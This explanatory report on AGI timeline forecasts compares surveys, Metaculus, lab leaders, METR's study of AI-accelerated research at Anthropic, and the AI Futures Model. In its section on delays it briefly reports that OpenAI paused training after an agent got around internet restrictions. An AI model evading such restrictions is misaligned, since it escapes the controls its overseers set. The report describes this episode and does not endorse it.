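The result depends mostly on the initial guess. If the first trial has a 1/50 chance of success, six failures lower the chance for the next trial only to 1/56. Davidson makes the same point about the decades since Dartmouth. Past failure is not strong evidence that AGI is far away, and anyone who now gives AGI a very low probability must have thought from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

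One reader of the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless, arguing that there is no clear-cut "first trial" and that its chance of success has nothing to do with that of later trials. Davidson agrees that real research isn't a series of identical trials. He argues that a forecaster can treat the formula as a distribution over how much time, work or compute AGI will take, and that the inputs matter more than the formula. This answers the objection to the mathematics, but a forecaster still has to choose the most important input by judgment.

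He also tested models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. The chance of success then starts very low, rises to a peak and slowly declines. After a few decades, these models agreed with the simple one to within a factor of two, because they don't assume that anyone knows how many steps remain. A forecaster who knew that only one breakthrough was missing would get a very different answer, but nobody knows how many are missing.

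The larger weakness is that the method ignores everything except the failures and the effort. It treats GPT-1, which could barely sustain a paragraph, and GPT-6, which solves research mathematics, as equally informative failures. In 2021, Davidson thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026, it probably makes near-term probabilities too low, at least for definitions of AGI that cover only work done at a computer.

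When Epoch AI later compared forecasting models, the respondents gave Davidson's method 28% of the weight and Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors 50%. Davidson's method put the chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2050 at 11%, and Cotra's put it at 47%. It makes sense to give Davidson's method less weight if you trust the evidence about compute. Someone who agrees with LeCun that progress in language models is weak evidence of how close AGI is has more reason to stay near 11%.

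## What surveys, forecasting panels and laboratory leaders say

Estimates of the distance to AGI based on index scores, task lengths, compute or base rates can be checked against what other people expect. The comparison is fair only if both forecasts concern the same target and the same probability, and if the reader knows when each forecaster answered. Most forecasters give a year, which this section converts into generations using two generation lengths, 13 months (the time from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra) and 21 months (the average for the two generations since GPT-4).

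### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a small research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) drew 738 responses from recent authors at two machine-learning conferences. In October 2023 the group widened the sample to six conferences and journals and received 2,778 responses, which Katja Grace and colleagues analyzed in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The group published the latest round in September 2026, but researchers had answered it in December 2024, before GPT-5 existed. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in that round the group invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580.

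The best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the stricter sense, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2022 the researchers as a group gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060 (2059 in Portfolio's account). The date for a 50% chance moved to 2047 in 2023 and to 2042 in the latest round.

Respondents were also asked when every occupation could be fully automated. The 50% dates were 2164, 2116 and 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but respondents put it 104 years later in the 2022 survey and 56 years later in the latest one. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires economic deployment, but AI Impacts asked whether machines could do the jobs, not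 whether employers would use them. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps "occupation" makes respondents think of particular jobs that seem hard to automate, such as surgery, while "every task" is abstract.

The form of the question also affects the forecast. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used two forms, as earlier rounds had. Some respondents named the year in which HLMI becomes 10%, 50% or 90% likely, and others gave the probability of HLMI within a fixed number of years. Answers given as probabilities tend to imply later dates. In the 2016 round, respondents who named a year put the 50% point 40 years away, but those who gave a probability for HLMI within 40 years said 30%. Both groups came from the same population, so at least one form of the question distorts what researchers believe. Sarma and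 colleagues estimate that framing can shift a date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

Analysts then have to turn thousands of such answers into one date. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes two steps that both take judgment: fitting a curve to the three points each respondent gives, and combining the curves. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 40% and 10%. The average is 47%, which puts the 50% date just after 2040, but the middle researcher, at 40%, would put it later. AI Impacts averages the probabilities, so 2047 is the year the average reaches 50%, not the year the typical respondent named.

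The 50% date also doesn't show how uncertain the researchers are. In 2023 they gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, so a laboratory leader who expects AGI in 2028 is predicting something they considered unlikely but possible.

A response rate of 10% leaves room for bias, since people with strong opinions about AGI may be more willing to answer. Grace and colleagues checked for this in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, though respondents could still have held different opinions from non-respondents. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that critics underrate the survey's methods, partly because the group described them too briefly in 2022. The team behind the latest round acknowledges that its sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. The AAAI survey also leans toward academia.

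A forecaster who expects to move the date earlier next year should move it now, so several revisions toward earlier dates suggest that researchers have been slow to take in new evidence. The HLMI date moved five years earlier between October 2023 and December 2024. If it kept moving at that pace until December 2026, it would now be about 2033. That is a guess about what researchers would say today, and the pace can be uneven, since the previous revision, between 2022 and 2023, was 13 years.

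Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* provides some evidence of opinion after GPT-6 Astra. It reports an online poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% thought AGI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it within three to five, which puts the median answer between late 2029 and late 2031. Yet 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. Together, this group and those who thought AGI existed or would arrive within five years add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of respondents must have held both views. The sample is small, and AI Impacts' surveys deserve much more weight for their method, though not for their timeliness.

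### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, in a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert forecast AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey's definition of AGI is demanding because AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and falling short in just one would delay the date.

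Those medians are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The panel's median estimate is an 80% chance that most panelists will agree by then that AGI exists. Someone who holds both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Their unconditional probability would reach 50% later, when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. Requiring panelists to agree may add a further delay, as the argument over Astra suggests.

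The Institute also asked about METR's time horizons, and the experts' forecasts seem inconsistent. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the experts' median forecast for reaching eight hours was 2030. The superforecasters' answers were much more consistent: they expected 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2028. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they may have answered each question separately.

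METR's original doubling time was seven months. At the more recent 3.6 months, a time horizon of 1.5 hours would have grown to about 7.5 hours by the end of 2026. Naam's estimate from benchmarks is higher still, at nine hours in October. If that is roughly right, the panel underestimated progress in the part of its forecast that is easiest to check. It could still be right about AGI in 2050, since Naam finds much shorter horizons on real work, but that date deserves somewhat less weight.

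*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticizes how the Institute worded and presented an earlier question. The Institute stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes every software engineer. But the panelists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best description of 2030. These are different quantities, because someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" thinks there is no chance that most of the panel will.

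### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus's fixed criteria avoid some of these problems. As of July 26, 2026, its forecast for the first "weakly general AI" was August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters. Its forecast for the "first general AI system", which must also meet a robotics requirement, was October 2032, based on about 1,900.

Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts of this kind fell from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even where the criteria include robotics. If the five-year figure applies to the harder question, the forecast has since moved from about 2030 to 2032, so forecasts don't always move earlier. A Metaculus date can also be slightly later than the date of the capability itself, because someone has to run the required tests.

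### How laboratory leaders' dates have moved

In late 2025 Demis Hassabis estimated that AGI was five to ten years away, or roughly late 2030 to late 2035. By October 2026 he was saying two to three years, or October 2028 to October 2029. Press accounts differ on his estimates in between. In about a year, the near end of his range moved two years earlier and the far end six. No one has announced solutions to the problems that he still called unsolved in April.

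Other leaders' dates have moved less, or in ways that are harder to interpret. Mustafa Suleyman forecast about 2030 in both December 2024 and November 2025, but the second forecast was for an easier target. In spring 2026, Greg Brockman expected AGI within a couple of years, and by September he believed OpenAI had reached it. Either progress was much faster than he expected or his standard changed.

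Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is unusual in giving a probability for his forecast. In May 2026 he gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without people, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The same paper cites experts and superforecasters who, in August 2025, gave an 8 to 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The two forecasts concern different events and were made about nine months apart, but they are hard to reconcile because a system that could build its own successor would probably cause such an acceleration.

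Company leaders may know things that panelists don't, because they see unreleased models and records of how their own researchers use AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives two examples of such records that became public. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had made them about four times as productive, a figure the paper describes as probably too high. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. In November 2026, Anthropic was using one model internally beyond the one on sale, which puts its staff perhaps a year ahead of everyone else. That lead can't account for a 20-year difference in forecasts unless the unreleased model does something wholly new.

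Laboratory leaders also have a plain commercial interest in predicting that AGI will arrive soon. AI companies now need outside money to pay for data centers, and investors pay more for a company that seems about to build AGI. Predicting an early date has drawbacks, since it invites regulation, but it would still be naive to treat a chief executive's forecast as a neutral estimate.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found that academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. People at the companies may be better informed, they may be influenced by financial interest, or people who already expect AGI soon may be more likely to work there. Twenty-five interviews can't separate these explanations, so it is sensible to count the laboratory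 leaders' views as one group of related opinions, not as several independent ones.

### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

The table converts each date into GPT generations counted from December 2026. If a forecast gives only a year, the count runs to the end of that year.

| Forecast | Target | Asked | 50% date | Generations at 13 months | Generations at 21 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
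| AI Impacts, 2022 round | HLMI | Summer 2022 | 2060 | 31 | 19 |
| Same | Full automation | Summer 2022 | 2164 | 127 | 79 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 round | HLMI | October 2023 | 2047 | 19 | 12 |
| Same | Full automation | October 2023 | 2116 | 83 | 51 |
| AI Impacts, latest round (Portfolio) | HLMI | December 2024 | 2042 | 15 | 9 |
| Same | Full automation | December 2024 | 2098 | 66 | 41 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Better than top professionals in all non-physical occupations | Spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | 22 | 14 |
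| Same, superforecasters | Same | Spring 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 | 19 | 12 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | July 2026 | August 2028 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system", robotics included | July 2026 | October 2032 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| Cybernews poll (Playtech) | Wide range of intellectual tasks | October 2026 | Late 2029 to late 2031 | 2.6 to 4.5 | 1.6 to 2.8 |
| Clark | AI that can build its successor | May 2026 | End of 2028, at 60% | 1.8 | 1.1 |
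| Hassabis | AGI | October 2026 | Late 2028 to late 2029, no probability | 1.7 to 2.6 | 1.0 to 1.6 |

The larger counts are only arithmetic, since nobody knows what a generation of AI will be in 2098 or whether there will still be generations. The smaller counts are more meaningful. The forecasts from Hassabis and the Cybernews respondents are within or close to "two to five generations", and the forecast for Metaculus's harder question is just outside that range at 13 months per generation. The forecasts from the large surveys and the Institute's panel are far above it at either generation length.

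The latest forecasts run from 2028 to 2098, a spread of 70 years. In AI Impacts' latest round, forecasts from one group of researchers in a single month differed by 56 years depending on whether the question was about occupations or tasks. Most of the spread therefore comes from what forecasters are asked to predict and how the question is worded. Forecasts for Metaculus's two definitions are only four years apart, so a change of definition matters much less to people who expect fast progress.

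Forecasters still disagree when their targets are roughly the same. Suleyman's forecast of five to seven years was 11 to 13 years earlier than that of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey. He gave it in the same month that they answered, and his target included physical labor, as HLMI does. The gap between Hassabis and the Institute's experts in 2026 is about 21 years, though the experts' higher standard accounts for part of it. After allowing for definitions, roughly one or two decades of disagreement remain, and framing effects could explain up to 15 years of that. AI Impacts also found large differences between individual researchers answering the same question. Sarma and colleagues note that even people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

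Averaging the dates in the table would be a mistake because they forecast different events. A more useful approach is to find the row closest to one's own definition of AGI and work out which assumption would have to change to reach its date. For example, the task-length method puts a working year at 50% success 1.6 generations away at the faster doubling rate, or around September 2028. The same method gives about 19 generations if it uses OpenAI's slow gains at 80% success on real research tasks, which is close to the 22 generations forecast by the Institute's experts. Forecasters who expect AGI in either 2028 or 2050 therefore have to justify their assumption about whether reliability on real work will soon improve much faster than it did in 2026, as the earlier date requires.

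## Converting generations into dates

Mustafa Suleyman's estimate of "two to five generations" could be converted into dates only because he also said that a generation takes 18 to 24 months. Most other conversions have used a fixed length of 13 or 21 months, but the actual length keeps changing. GPT-4 came about 33 months after GPT-3, GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, and GPT-6 Astra came 13 months after GPT-5.

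If every generation takes 13 months, three take 39. If the first takes 13 and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, the lengths are 13, 10.4 and 8.3 months, and three take only 32. In general,

total time = L × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

where L is the length of the first generation, n is the number of generations, and q is the length of each one divided by the length of the one before. The table applies this to two, three and five generations, counting from December 2026.

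| Length of a generation | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 21 months | June 2030 | March 2032 | September 2035 |
| 13 months, then 20% longer each time | May 2029 | November 2030 | January 2035 |
| Always 13 months | February 2029 | March 2030 | May 2032 |
| 13 months, then 20% shorter each time | November 2028 | August 2029 | August 2030 |
| 13 months, then half as long each time | August 2028 | November 2028 | January 2029 |

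If only two generations remain, the estimated dates for AGI differ by six months depending on whether later generations get 20% longer or 20% shorter. If five remain, the dates differ by more than four years. Forecasters can therefore largely ignore acceleration unless they think AGI is several generations away.

The number of generations and the length of each must also use the same definition of a generation. Faster research doesn't make Nvidia release chips sooner, but it can make named models come out so often that each adds very little. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Counting each as a generation would make a generation a month or two long. In the rest of this section, a generation is a fixed capability gain of 17 points on the ECI, the difference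 between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. At Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, that takes just under 15 months.

### When shorter steps become a runaway

If the first generation takes 13 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, infinitely many generations would fit into 65 months. If each takes half as long as the one before, they would fit into 26 months. No real process completes infinitely many generations in a finite time, so generations must stop getting shorter at some point. A forecaster has to estimate how far progress gets before then.

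Generations could keep getting shorter because AI does some of the research that produces the next AI. Suppose each generation takes 1.6 times as much research as the last, since the easiest discoveries come first. If new models make research twice as fast as it was a generation earlier, the next generation takes 80% as long (1.6/2). If they make it only 1.3 times as fast, the next generation takes 23% longer (1.6/1.3), even with AI's help.

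A runaway therefore requires the speed of research to grow by a larger factor than its difficulty in every generation. Doubling the speed once shortens the next generation, but later ones get longer again unless AI speeds up research further or companies keep adding people and computing power.

Experiments are the most immediate limit on the pace of progress. They run on chips, so even a thousand AI researchers with good ideas would have to wait for computing time. In a simple model where progress depends equally on research work and on computing power for experiments, doubling only the research work multiplies the pace of progress by √2, or about 1.4. If the final training run and safety tests take 4 of a generation's 13 months, speeding up the other 9 can't make the generation shorter than 4 months. Growth in training compute may also slow from about 2027, when runs can't get much longer,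 and fresh text is running short.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from an investigation METR conducted at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers carried it out. METR published the results on November 5, and Zvi quotes them at length. Anthropic gave the researchers benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, counts of code changes, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

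METR relied heavily on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that, by this measure, Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

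Overall, METR judged that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. That range is wider than the confidence interval, which covers only statistical error and not the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing.

The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. They guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of it, though they think other causes played a large part in late 2025. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the added 0.9, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.6 at the ends of METR's range. Employees told METR that AI mostly assists people and seldom contributes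 to research entirely on its own.

Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure in informal polls. Users of the best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In the simple model above, researchers who are 12 times as productive would make progress 3.5 times as fast, which is more than METR's highest figure. Either the staff overestimate the benefit or experiments limit progress more than that model assumes.

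The acceleration is hard to see from public models alone. Zvi notes that someone who looks only at those can argue that the pace was steady except for one jump, at Claude Mythos. The estimate of 1.9 includes unreleased models, whereas the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7 without the newest of them. Epoch AI's public index rose from 167 to 173 in the roughly three months after GPT-6 Astra, a rate of 24 points a year instead of 14. This is weak evidence of an acceleration because the uncertainty in a single model's score is nearly as large as the gain.

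METR listed reasons its estimate could be wrong in either direction, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. The estimate may be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It may be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and because growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

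METR saw no limit in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding because its view of the limits changed several times as it got more information. Those limits are the main factor in whether the acceleration can sustain itself, and according to Zvi, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them.

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. One skeptic of a runaway said the report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones.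 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, also called for far more concrete evidence.

Outsiders have reasons for suspicion besides the redactions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company whose research is accelerating looks more valuable. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on AI companies for access. But METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that it understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A company trying to exaggerate its speed is unlikely to have understated it there. The estimate of 1.9 deserves substantial weight, but the 80% attributed to AI is only an informed guess.

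### Evidence for a smaller or temporary speed-up

Controlled measurements have found much smaller benefits than Anthropic's employees report. In METR's experiment, AI made software developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR (2026) thinks this is probably a lower bound, because developers who expected to gain most from AI were less willing to take part or to submit tasks they might have to do without it. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour in the first study to $50, which may have changed who volunteered.

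People's own estimates probably err in the opposite direction. Participants in METR's early-2025 study overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points (METR, 2026). In METR's later survey, its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about that result.

The amount of code written is another indirect measure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) put that figure into several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. This assumes that a line of code is still as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful when a model can produce a thousand lines in a minute. Kwa notes that some of his METR colleagues disagree with him, and that an AI model checked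 the mathematics but a second person did not. Even if he is right, doubling researchers' output would multiply the speed of progress by only about 1.4 in the simple model above.

The acceleration could also have come from a rapid, one-time expansion of reinforcement learning, which *METR Time Horizons* predicts will end in 2026 or 2027. METR found that total training compute did not grow faster, but this doesn't rule out that cause, because a company can move compute from one stage of training to another. The finding also only partly undermines Alex Imas and Luis Garicano's explanation that spending and other inputs grew faster, because those inputs include staff and computing power for experiments.

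Records of real work inside OpenAI and Google are also evidence against a runaway, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time has hardly grown. Naam acknowledges that he uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published such detailed records. His evidence and METR's therefore come from different companies, and they also measure different things. Anthropic's models may be improving twice as fast on well-specified tasks while OpenAI's agents remain unreliable on ordinary ones. If so, the speed-up shortens the wait for easily tested capabilities much more than for the rest of AGI.

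A feedback loop can begin before AI replaces researchers. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research well before fully automating it. But the loop can sustain itself only if AI eventually takes over the parts of research that are now slowest. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

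### How the AI Futures Model calculates a date

The AI Futures Project has built the most detailed public model of this feedback. The model first estimates when a company will have an Automated Coder (AC), an AI so useful that the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It then simulates how automated coding and research speed up AI progress, up to the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

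*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes three ways to place AC on the scale of effective compute. The original one uses METR's time horizons, but nobody knows which horizon would amount to AC, or whether any finite one would. The second uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The third uses AI companies' revenue.

The forecasters prefer coding uplift. Their simple version of it assumes that uplift minus one, which is the extra speed due to AI, doubles at a steady rate:

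months to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at AC. The extra speed (uplift minus 1) then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts AC in May 2028.

The doubling time comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who estimated that their own uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. These estimates imply that the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubled every two months, but the forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually far above the trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly to defer to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The employees may exaggerate, but the doubling time is still correct if they always exaggerate the extra speed by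 the same factor.

A large error in the estimate of present uplift moves the date only moderately. If AI now makes engineers 1.2 times as fast instead of twice as fast (the top of METR's measured range), AC arrives in May 2029 instead of May 2028. An error in the doubling time matters about as much. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, AC arrives in November 2027.

Revenue is a less direct guide because customers pay for many things besides automated coding. Growth in combined revenue can also appear to accelerate when no company is growing faster. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the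 combined rate moves toward tenfold even if both companies keep growing at the same rates.

The three methods gave similar dates for AC, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. After AC, the simulation depends mostly on "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. In August the forecasters changed the model so that better algorithms take effect only after a new training run, which makes very sudden takeoffs less likely.

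### The model's forecasts during 2026

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report moving their forecasts earlier in April. METR's revised tasks and newly tested models showed faster growth in its time horizon, so Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon he considered necessary for AC from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The changes in August were smaller, but METR's November report led to large changes in their forecasts.

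| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

SAR is the harder milestone, so the last change is larger than it appears from the dates. Lifland had put SAR around 2030. In August he gave a 10% chance that AC would arrive after October 2070, so he was also very uncertain.

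In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect SAR in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, which is closer to what most people mean by AGI. They estimate that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the original *AI 2027* scenario. In August they had judged that events were moving 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The length of tasks AI can complete is still behind the scenario, so whether the scenario is on schedule depends on the measure.

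The November forecast rests on several calculations. One extends the recent growth of research taste in a straight line, which puts SAR in July or September 2027. It assumes no further acceleration, so the forecast doesn't require runaway acceleration. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI does gives late 2027, and extending employees' reported uplift gives mid-2028.

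The forecasters also used their existing model, which generates thousands of possible histories. They kept only the histories in which AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In half of these, SAR arrives by February 2027. Also requiring a factor of 1.2 in May gives later dates, because the factor then grows more slowly than in a typical history that reaches 1.7 in November.

This filtering relies on the least trustworthy part of the model. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, the probability of so large a speed-up by November was less than 4%. When an event happens that was very unlikely under a model, the model may be wrong, in which case its rare histories are a poor guide to what follows. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and reached no firm conclusion.

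The straight-line calculation has a different weakness, which is that nobody has a good measure of research taste. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations in its November tests useful, which is hard to reconcile with models having judgment close to a top researcher's. Most of the calculations also depend on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter, thinks the forecasts moved in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 slightly below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028, even with no slowdown. He also argues that people should have changed their minds months earlier, since AI companies had been describing the same acceleration. He warns against plans that work only if AI develops quickly or only if it develops slowly.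 His estimate for 2027 seems better supported than "likely", given how much depends on one redacted report.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, thought there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very many people or the government would be overthrown. Mother Jones calls this view an outlier even among people who worry about such risks, most of whom think extreme dangers are more likely years away. Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's automation data. He expected Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly to do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

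Converting the forecasts back into generations removes part of this disagreement. At 13 months per generation, December 2027 is less than one generation away. But if the leading models now gain 28 points a year on the ECI, twice Epoch AI's trend, they will gain about 1.6 generations' worth of capability by then. Someone who thinks SAR is one and a half generations away can therefore agree with the AI Futures Project about 2027, as long as the doubled pace holds across the field.

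### Delays by choice

A forecast based only on what is technically possible can be wrong if companies or governments decide to wait. OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026 and held back its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September it paused other training of its most capable models after an agent got around internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

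Shelving a release delays customers' access to a model, but the model already exists and the company may be able to use it for research. The public delay for GPT-6.2 Astra was short, since customers got it in November. Pausing training delays the next model, although a two-week pause adds less than 4% to a 13-month generation.

A pause also affects the estimate differently from a slower pace. If three generations would take 32 months, a complete six-month pause extends that to 38 months, while halving the pace for the whole period doubles it to 64. The real delay from a pause may be shorter than six months, because new chips keep arriving and researchers keep thinking while training has stopped.

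If only one company pauses, the delay to the first AGI can't be much longer than that company's lead. The best model on the ECI has typically stayed on top for about seven weeks. If the leader stopped for six months and its rivals carried on, one of them would probably catch up within a couple of months. A pause by all the leading companies would cause a much longer delay.

Such a pause is a real possibility. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI later proposed using perplexity to set the pace. If companies agreed on how much perplexity could fall each year, the agreement would determine how long a base-model generation lasts, and past trends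 would no longer predict it.

A forecaster can allow for this by giving one probability without a slowdown, another with one, and a third for the slowdown itself:

P(by the date) = P(no slowdown) × P(by the date, without one) + P(slowdown) × P(by the date, with one)

Suppose someone gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and 20% with one, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 48%. They can then truthfully say that SAR is likely by then if nobody slows down, but slightly less likely than not overall.

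Forecasters who assume no slowdown need to define what counts as one. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts assumed that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, while its November forecast assumed only "no substantial deliberate slowdown". OpenAI's two-week pause breaks the first condition but probably not the second. A forecaster could define a slowdown as at least three months in which the three leading companies all stop training larger models. Otherwise, a forecaster who turns out to be wrong can blame any pause, however short.

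## Stating the uncertainty

A range such as Suleyman's "two to five generations" could mean several things. The speaker may be certain that AGI will take between two and five generations. They may mean an 80% interval, with a 10% chance that AGI arrives earlier and a 10% chance that it arrives later. Or they may be expressing a hunch, with no specific probability in mind.

Suppose AGI then takes six generations, which is outside the forecast range. A forecaster who was certain of the range was wrong. One who meant it as an 80% interval may have been reasonable, since one outcome in five should fall outside such an interval. If the range was only a hunch, nobody can mark it right or wrong. The forecast can't be scored unless the forecaster says which they meant.

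### Giving each number a probability

The remedy is to assign a probability to each possible number of generations. The figures below illustrate this method and are not an estimate of when AGI will arrive.

| Generations until AGI | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 20% | 30% |
| Three | 20% | 50% |
| Four | 10% | 60% |
| Five | 10% | 70% |
| More than five, or never by this route | 30% | 100% |

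A forecaster with these beliefs could honestly say "two to five generations", because that range has a 60% chance. But listeners wouldn't learn that the forecaster also sees a 30% chance of more than five and a 10% chance of fewer than two.

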